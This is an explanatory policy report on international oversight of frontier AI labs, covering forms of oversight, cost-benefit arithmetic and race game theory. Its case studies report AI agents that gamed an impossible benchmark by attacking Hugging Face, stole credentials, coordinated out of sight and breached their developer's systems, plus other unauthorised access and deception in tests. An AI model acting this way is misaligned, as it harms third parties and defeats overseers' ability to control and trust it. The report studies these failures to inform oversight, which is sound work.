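# Early international oversight of AI labs: what it could prevent and what it costs in disclosure, compliance and delay

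## What early international oversight of AI labs means

Proposals for international oversight of AI labs would have governments jointly monitor, and in some versions restrict, the development of the most capable AI systems. Supporters think this could lower the chance of a catastrophe. Critics object that inspectors and rivals might learn labs' secrets, that compliance would take money and staff time, and that useful technology would arrive later. The dispute over early oversight is about whether governments should accept these drawbacks now, before any catastrophe has shown that oversight is needed.

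An AI lab is a company or institute, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policy documents often call frontier models. Oversight means that outsiders can see what a lab does, judge it against a standard and, in stronger forms, stop it. The standard can be a law or something looser, such as the lab's own promises.

A tail risk is an outcome with low probability and extreme harm, such as a catastrophe caused by an AI system. The name refers to the thin ends of a probability curve. People can learn little about such risks from experience. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, it would be about 99 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely help anyone tell which yearly chance was correct.

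### Forms of oversight, from lightest to strictest

Proposals differ most in what outsiders get to see and what they can do about it.

| Form | What information moves | Who receives it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The lab's account of the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it intends | Everyone | The lab; others can only criticise, or take their business elsewhere |
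| Incident report | An account of a failure, after the event | A government office, sometimes other labs | The office can warn others or open an inquiry |
| Outside testing | The model's behaviour on the testers' tasks | A government institute or a private firm | The lab, unless a law gives the result some force |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal documents, unreleased models, talk with staff | An outside assessor who works inside the lab with access close to an employee's | The lab; the evaluator can warn managers and, within limits, the public |
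| Inspection with power to verify | Records, logs and computers that the inspectors pick | An inspectorate that answers to one or more governments | Those governments, which can declare a breach and impose penalties |
| Licensing with power to halt | Whatever the licensing body demands as a condition | The licensing body | The body itself, which can refuse, suspend or attach conditions |

At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies jointly committed to safety plans. They agreed to keep risks below thresholds set in advance, to check whether their safeguards were adequate, and to be "appropriately transparent" with outsiders, including governments. The weakness of such a plan is that it tells readers what the lab intends to do, but they cannot tell from the plan alone whether the lab does it.

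Incident reports contain facts about what a lab's systems did, but they come late, and only if the lab notices the failure and admits it. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force, told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. That incident led to the task force's first action.

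Outside testing can find problems before a model is released, while there is still time to fix them, but the lab may not be required to do so. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs may give US national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattack. The scheme is voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Under that order alone, an agency that found an alarming problem would have to persuade the lab to fix it.

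A tester usually gives a model tasks. An embedded evaluator can also read staff debates about whether the model is ready, under a contract that specifies what the evaluator may publish. In both cases the lab decides whom to admit and on what terms. Inspection takes away at least part of that choice because its purpose is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Inspectors can't do this if they see only what the lab selects for them. Licensing goes further by making the lab wait for permission, as a drug company must wait for approval to sell a medicine.

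Along the order from light to strict, overseers' access to information and their power to restrict labs need not increase together. A regulator could forbid training runs above a certain size and check little more than how many chips a lab runs and for how long, without reading its code. An embedded evaluator may know nearly everything about a model but have no power to delay it, even by a day. The distinction matters because how much a lab discloses depends mainly on how much outsiders see, while how long it waits depends mainly on what they can forbid.

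### Three meanings of "early"

People who call for early oversight can mean different things by "early", so a date that is early in one sense may be late in another.

People who call for early oversight most often mean oversight that begins before harm has occurred. Some harm has already occurred. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had bypassed a mechanism that should have isolated it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The breach was a fairly clear warning but nowhere near a catastrophe, so oversight that began now would still precede the harm it is meant to prevent.

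"Early" can also mean before a given capability exists, for example before any model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This definition depends on what models can do, whether or not they have harmed anyone. It is hard to tell when a capability first appears, because it can exist inside a lab for months before the public sees it, and testers can miss it. Regulators therefore often use a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which a model or training run falls under the rules. A lab knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The drawback is that training methods improve, so a later model may reach the same ability with less computation and fall below the threshold.

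A third group uses "early" to mean before firms and states have settled positions to defend. Parties accept a rule more easily while nobody knows whom it will hurt, and before anyone has built a business or a military programme that depends on not having it. By the autumn of 2026 the companies had much to defend. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relayed press reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a company can acknowledge the danger and still have a lot of money at stake in how governments respond.

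An oversight regime that started in December 2026 would come before any catastrophe, but after at least one model had broken into another company's systems and well after the leading labs had something to lose.

### National, allied and global oversight

In national oversight, one government regulates the labs on its own territory. It can enforce its rules through courts and police, but its authority mostly ends at the border. In allied oversight, several friendly governments share standards, inspectors or test results. Secrets stay among partners that already share some of them, but labs in rival countries are not covered. Global oversight would include the rivals, above all the United States and China. Under some proposals, an international body would run it. Each side would have to admit outsiders to facilities it regards as strategic.

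The usual argument for international oversight is that the risks cross borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and holds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This claim is about where harm could occur, so a government could agree with it and still prefer national inspectors who share their findings with colleagues abroad.

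Reach and strictness also vary independently. Two governments that would never license each other's labs might still agree to report accidents to each other. "International oversight" can therefore mean anything from a shared inbox for incident reports to a body that can stop a training run in another country, and an argument against such a body may not apply to the inbox.

### The US baseline in December 2026

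The United States is home to most of the leading labs, so its existing arrangements are the natural comparison for international oversight. The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later statements name SpaceX instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but their companies did not sign. According to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea and the draft came from Meta's chief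 executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

The Accord contains four commitments. Companies are to run internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team is to manage these controls, an external auditor is to verify that they work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs. Deutscher noted that the six signatories already had several of these practices in place.

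It had no timetable at first. On 3 December the companies met the task force and accepted dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out from the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

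The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The Accord's text does say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Some US states and the European Union already have binding laws on AI labs.

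Compared with the forms of oversight above, the Accord amounts to an outside audit that the lab commissions. The lab gives information to an auditor it pays, and the auditor reports to the lab's board. Under the four commitments, as the press described them, the auditor's findings do not go to the US government, and no foreign government is involved.

### How to count gains and costs

Oversight pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than what it costs:

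(p0 − p1) × L > D + K + B

Here p0 is the chance of catastrophe without the oversight, p1 is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. D is the disclosure cost, the harm to a lab or state from information that oversight reveals, including trade secrets and military secrets. K is the compliance overhead, the money, staff time and computing spent on meeting the rules and proving that they have been met. B is the cost of delay, the benefits lost because oversight makes AI systems arrive later. Both chances must cover the same period, and L and the three costs must use the same unit. Money is the convenient unit, although most of L would be lives.

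For a new international scheme, p0, the chance "without the oversight in question", is the chance under the Accord and the laws already in force. If the auditors whom the labs are to hire by 31 December are good, p0 is lower and an international inspectorate could prevent less. The auditors' fees are not part of K, because the labs would pay them even without the new scheme.

Oversight can raise the chance of catastrophe, a possibility that is easy to overlook. In that case p1 is higher than p0, and the left side of the inequality is negative. This could happen if inspectors' files leaked and a careless developer obtained a dangerous model or the methods for building one. It could also happen if an inspection revealed how close a rival had come, and the leading lab cut its safety testing to stay ahead. A leak can therefore appear in both D and p1 without being double-counted, because D covers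 the commercial or military damage and p1 covers the added danger of catastrophe.

The numbers in this example are invented. If an inspection scheme lowered the chance of catastrophe over ten years from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, the scheme would prevent an expected loss of $500 billion (0.5 percent of $100 trillion). If disclosure cost $60 billion, compliance $40 billion and delay $250 billion, the total cost would be $350 billion, leaving an expected net benefit of $150 billion.

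If leaks add 0.3 percentage points to the risk, p1 rises to 1.8 percent. The scheme still reduces the risk, but its expected gain falls to $200 billion, which is less than its $350 billion of costs. If leaks and a faster race add 0.7 points instead, p1 rises to 2.2 percent. The scheme then does $200 billion of expected harm on top of its costs, leaving the world $550 billion worse off in expectation.

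Nobody can measure p0 or p1 anywhere near this precisely, but the inequality still gives a break-even point, which is the costs divided by the loss. In the invented case, the scheme has to cut the risk by 0.35 percentage points to be worth having. For someone who thinks the loss would be ten times as large, a cut of only 0.035 points is enough. A large enough L justifies almost any oversight that reduces the risk. But if oversight increases the risk, for example through leaks, a larger L makes that increase more harmful, so the people who fear catastrophe most have the most reason to care about leaks.

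The sum also includes everyone affected. Labs and their home governments would carry most of D and K, while the loss could fall on people anywhere, so a lab may have sound commercial reasons to resist a scheme that passes the test for the world as a whole. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, made a related complaint about the Accord, quoted by Duball, that race dynamics drive developers to unsafe decisions and the public bears the costs. Conversely, a government whose firms trail the leaders might welcome inspections that fail the test, since most of the secrets at risk would belong to other countries' firms.

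## How outside oversight could prevent a catastrophe

The gain from oversight is the fall in the chance of catastrophe, p0 − p1. Overseers can prevent a catastrophe only if several conditions are all met. A danger has to exist inside a lab, such as a model that attacks other companies' computers or risky tests that nobody watches. Outsiders have to be able to see it, recognise it as dangerous and report it to a person or body with the authority to intervene. That person or body then has to act before the harm occurs.

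### Multiplying along the chain

Each step's percentage is the chance that it succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying these percentages gives the chance that all the steps succeed. All the percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Overseers can halt work | Overseers can only advise |
|---|---|---|
| The danger arises at a lab under oversight, some time before it does harm | 80% | 80% |
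| Overseers can see evidence of it | 70% | 70% |
| They recognise it as dangerous | 60% | 60% |
| They report it to someone with authority | 90% | 90% |
| That person or body acts in time | 70% | 10% |
| All five steps succeed | 21% | 3% |

No step in the scheme with power to halt is worse than 60 percent, yet the scheme would prevent only about a fifth of catastrophes. That might still be enough. In the invented case used earlier, the chance of catastrophe over ten years was 2 percent, and a scheme had to cut it by 0.35 percentage points to cover its costs. Preventing 21 percent of catastrophes cuts the risk by 0.42 points, so the scheme pays. The advisory scheme cuts it by 0.06 points. Better inspectors could not rescue it: with every other step certain to succeed, a 10 percent chance of timely action would still cap the cut at 0.2 points. (An advisory scheme would also cost less, so it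 would have a lower bar to clear.)

The multiplication leaves out the benefit that oversight can bring before an overseer sees anything, because a lab that expects outside reviewers may check its own records more carefully. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes something similar. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and labs' safety claims, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident. The review therefore helped bring the incident to light, but only about seven months after it happened in January.

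### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the fullest test of these steps so far. OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

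Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake by the benchmark's developers. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. No person had told them to attack it, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms and, between 13 and 19 July, parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first bad behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

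The chain broke at the second step, because neither OpenAI nor any outsider saw the evidence in OpenAI's logs in time. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that same month, found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The report was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that labs use internally, and OpenAI and three other companies took part. Outsiders therefore knew of the general tendency about two months before the breach, but they could not predict from it which test would go wrong, and METR had no power to make a lab change how it ran its tests.

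An embedded evaluator probably wouldn't have caught the attack by reading transcripts. Over a thousand relevant transcripts were mixed in with those of tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent's transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Only automated monitoring could have kept up. However, an evaluator could have asked the staff in charge beforehand whether anyone was monitoring the tests and who could stop them. Outsiders may be able to see dangerous practices more easily than dangerous properties of a model, and in this case the practices mattered at least as much.

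### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI then let outsiders in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
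- whether they collaborated;
- whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, a question OpenAI asked them to add.

Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. The investigators also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would want answers to most of these questions.

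The investigators could not query the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves; they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and expanded the set to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimated that these covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. METR thanked OpenAI for the additional access, but OpenAI could have ended the work after the first two days.

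The investigators had a lot of text and little time, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no specific case of an analyst deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. Access to records therefore helps overseers less than it seems if they must rely on a similar model to read them.

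OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the omissions noted in the report. The investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

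### Why California's reporting law did not apply

None of this was compulsory. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but the breach did not trigger it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents broke into another company's real systems, but they did so during an evaluation, and the harm was to computers and credentials.

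That definition is a poor fit for tail risks. Overseers of such risks have to learn from near misses, most of which injure nobody. Civil aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for this reason. If labs must report incidents only after bodily injury, regulators will miss many that could warn them of something worse. The exception for evaluations is easier to defend, since labs test models to provoke bad behaviour and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the regulator. But the exception makes little sense once the behaviour has spread beyond the test to someone else's computers. The White House task force later instructed labs to report incidents, which may fill part of this gap.

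### Recognising a danger before it does harm

Judging whether a model could do serious damage before it has done any is much harder than recognizing that something is wrong after AI agents have broken into a company.

Anthropic attempts such a judgement in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument relies partly on the claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had.

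In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the risk was low as of July. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

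That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends mainly on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model is fairly safe even if it is misaligned, but as models improve, reviewers will have to judge their safety from the kind of evidence about safeguards and alignment that they found inadequate.

The reviewers were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. How much a verdict of "low" should reassure a reader depends on how often reviewers would reach it when the risk is high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers would call a truly low risk "low" 95 percent of the time. If they would also call a high risk "low" 60 percent of the time, their verdict of "low" should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14 percent.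 If they would make that mistake 10 percent of the time, it should reduce the estimate to under 3 percent.

Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may detect that they are being tested more often than it believes. On this view, it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against.

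More access helps with some of this. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internal workings each could see. When the task was to catch a developer passing off a false response as the model's own, seeing the internal workings was decisive. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, a little internal access helped a great deal, and access to further layers added little. For kinds of lies that were not in the detector's training data, more access did not always help, although a larger detector did. These were simulations, and the models in the first task were tiny. But the result on unfamiliar lies is relevant to tail risks, because the danger that overseers most need to catch may be of a kind they have never seen.

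Evaluators with better access can at least disagree with a lab in more detail. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model crosses it, and here two informed groups could read the evidence differently.

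Outsiders would have struggled to settle the question. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but a government reading them would have had to take METR's word for much of the evidence behind them.

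### Whether advice without authority is enough

In each of these cases the lab invited the overseers. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks such arrangements will fail. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to a plan for slowing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which included embedded evaluators at every leading lab. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf answered that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of enormous fines.

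Karpf prefers the comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Karpf worries partly about money, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as Anthropic employees doing similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that if the evaluators earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

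Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics see METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as disqualifying, and that many safety organisations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It also disclosed that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because access would not depend on an invitation from the lab.

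The record so far does not fit the Enron comparison very well. METR's reviewers called a central part of Anthropic's argument far from adequate, and Anthropic let them publish that. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, the second of which anticipated revisions it expected the company to make to the public report. Captured auditors don't usually behave like this. But the evidence is incomplete, because when a lab uses a veto, the public may never learn that there was a review. The published disagreements also never required a lab to give up a major product, and the hardest test of an evaluator's independence is a finding that threatens a launch worth billions.

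Karpf's critics can reply that access has to come before enforcement. A regulator cannot fine a lab for an unsafe model without some way of telling which models are unsafe, and Cotra argues that nobody has a reliable one. An outsider first has to examine how labs train and monitor their models and work out a reasonable standard. A law that set the standard now might require labs to pass benchmarks that models can learn to game.

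This is a good argument for settling the details of the standard later, but a weaker one for letting labs decide whether to admit evaluators, because a legislature can require access before it decides what counts as safe. Bank supervisors have the right to inspect banks' books without needing a complete theory of banking crises. Amodei's plan, as Karpf summarises it, would itself make outside evaluation mandatory. Karpf therefore seems right about authority and Cotra about the science. A law could address both points by requiring access first and adding safety standards as evaluators learn more.

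Even then, someone has to act on what the evaluators find. Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, so labs evidently can act on a warning without an order. But these warnings were public and embarrassing, and the slowdowns were brief or partial. In the table above, raising the chance of timely action from 10 percent to 70 percent changed the result sevenfold. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer for a voluntary scheme when only insiders can see the warning.

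### Dangers that oversight of labs cannot reach

Overseers can inspect only the labs they know about. A government might train a powerful model in a secret military programme, or a company might hide a project from its regulator. If 40 percent of the risk of catastrophe came from such undeclared projects (another invented figure), perfect oversight of every declared lab would remove at most 60 percent of the risk. Strict oversight could increase the undeclared share by giving developers a reason to hide. Governments would need other ways to find these projects, such as intelligence work or tracking sales of advanced chips.

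Overseers can also lack authority over developers they know about. Olson reported that Chinese start-ups had made most of the best open models, and that China was unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. American evaluators working in American labs have no control over those Chinese models. Overseers' objections to any open model can help only before its release, because afterwards copies exist on machines all over the world, and no inspector can recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards.

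Some dangers may develop too fast for outside oversight to prevent. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A model could pass its last inspection and become dangerous during the next stage of training. The agents launched their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and most had stopped within about two days. An evaluator who noticed it on the first evening would have needed someone at OpenAI with the power to shut the agents down that night. A foreign inspectorate that had to consult several governments would almost certainly have been too late, unless those governments had agreed in advance on who could give the order.

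## What oversight gains and loses by being international

A government can make every lab on its territory run the same safety checks, but it cannot make their rivals abroad do so. If American labs had to wait for inspectors and Chinese labs did not, the US government might relax its rules to help its labs keep up, and the Chinese government could do the same if the situation were reversed. International oversight could ease that pressure, but governments with opposed interests would have to agree on a standard, who the inspectors would be, and what to do about anyone who cheats.

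### Why rivals skip checks that both would accept

Suppose, with invented numbers, states A and B each decide whether to accept outside checks on their labs or skip them and move faster. Being first to build a far more powerful AI system is worth 10 points, and coming second is worth nothing. A state that skips the checks while the other accepts them is certain to come first, and if both skip them, each has an even chance. If either skips them, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both accept them, progress is slower and safer, and each gets 6 points.

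Skipping alone is then worth 8 points (80 percent of 10), and skipping together is worth half as much to each.

| | B accepts checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts checks | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A skips checks | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A scores higher by skipping the checks, whatever B does. If B accepts them, A gets 8 points instead of 6, and if B skips them, A gets 4 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 4 points, although each would have got 6 if both had accepted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

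Inspectors might deter cheating. Suppose each state admits inspectors who detect skipped checks 75 percent of the time, soon enough for the other state to start skipping checks too. A state that cheats then gets 8 points a quarter of the time and 4 points otherwise, an average of 5, which is less than the 6 points for complying. No fine is needed, because the other state's response is a large enough penalty. In this example, inspection deters cheating if the chance of timely detection is above 50 percent.

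Even so, the two states may never reach an agreement. A state that complied while the other cheated would average 3 points, but would get 4 by skipping from the start. Each will comply only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to comply.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, the countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Real governments may disagree about the risks, so the model may make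 cooperation look easier than it is.

### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, winning would be dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An advantage that large would require the system's abilities to grow extremely fast, which is when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to threaten their own country's democracy.

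On this view, each state would rather hold back than race if the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the same structure by its older name, the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument needs this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine, or about 11 percent. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

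That conclusion depends heavily on giving a lone winner only 2 points. In the table above, a lone winner got 8, because the chance of catastrophe was only 20 percent. If that chance rose above 40 percent, winning alone would be worth less than the 6 points for mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma even without inspectors. Two governments in the same race could therefore disagree about which game they are in. The one that thinks the danger is small will be tempted to cheat, and the other has to guess whether its rival thinks that.

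Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to think the danger of a race is large. A state that races might lose or provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. They acknowledge reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Loss of control worries them most, because a race leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever is least cautious.

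They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If this is right, American talk of a race could start one. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a state would want to hide, which is a good reason to want inspectors.

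### When the leader refuses

The examples so far assumed evenly matched states. Suppose instead that A is ahead and expects to win a race 90 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 7.2 points to A (80 percent of 90 percent of 10), compared with 6 for mutual checks. A will refuse the checks, and better inspectors won't change that, because A prefers racing even if B wouldn't cheat. B expects only 0.8 points from racing, so it would accept almost any agreement.

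A would accept if it thought its chance of winning was below 75 percent or the chance of catastrophe was above a third. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is. An unequal deal worth 8 points to A and 4 to B would leave both better off than racing, if B could trust A to keep sharing the benefits once B had fallen too far behind to threaten A.

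President Trump talks like the leader in this example. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. So short a lead could be a reason to bargain, but it is a weaker reason for a government that expects AI to take over AI research, because even a small lead could then become permanent. Such a government would be most inclined to refuse to bargain when the danger of losing control of AI was greatest.

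### Three designs for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence.

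| Design | Who inspects whom | Who enforces | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | National regulators inspect labs; the organisation checks the regulators | Member states, through their own trade laws | Members ban imports that contain the outsiders' AI and can deny them chips |
| IAEA-style agency | National regulators inspect labs; the agency monitors national rules and may later audit data centres | States that control the export of advanced chips | They cannot import advanced chips |
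| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Inspectors monitor chips and data centres; the United States and China also check each other | A coalition under a US–China council | They face sanctions, and the coalition disrupts dangerous projects |

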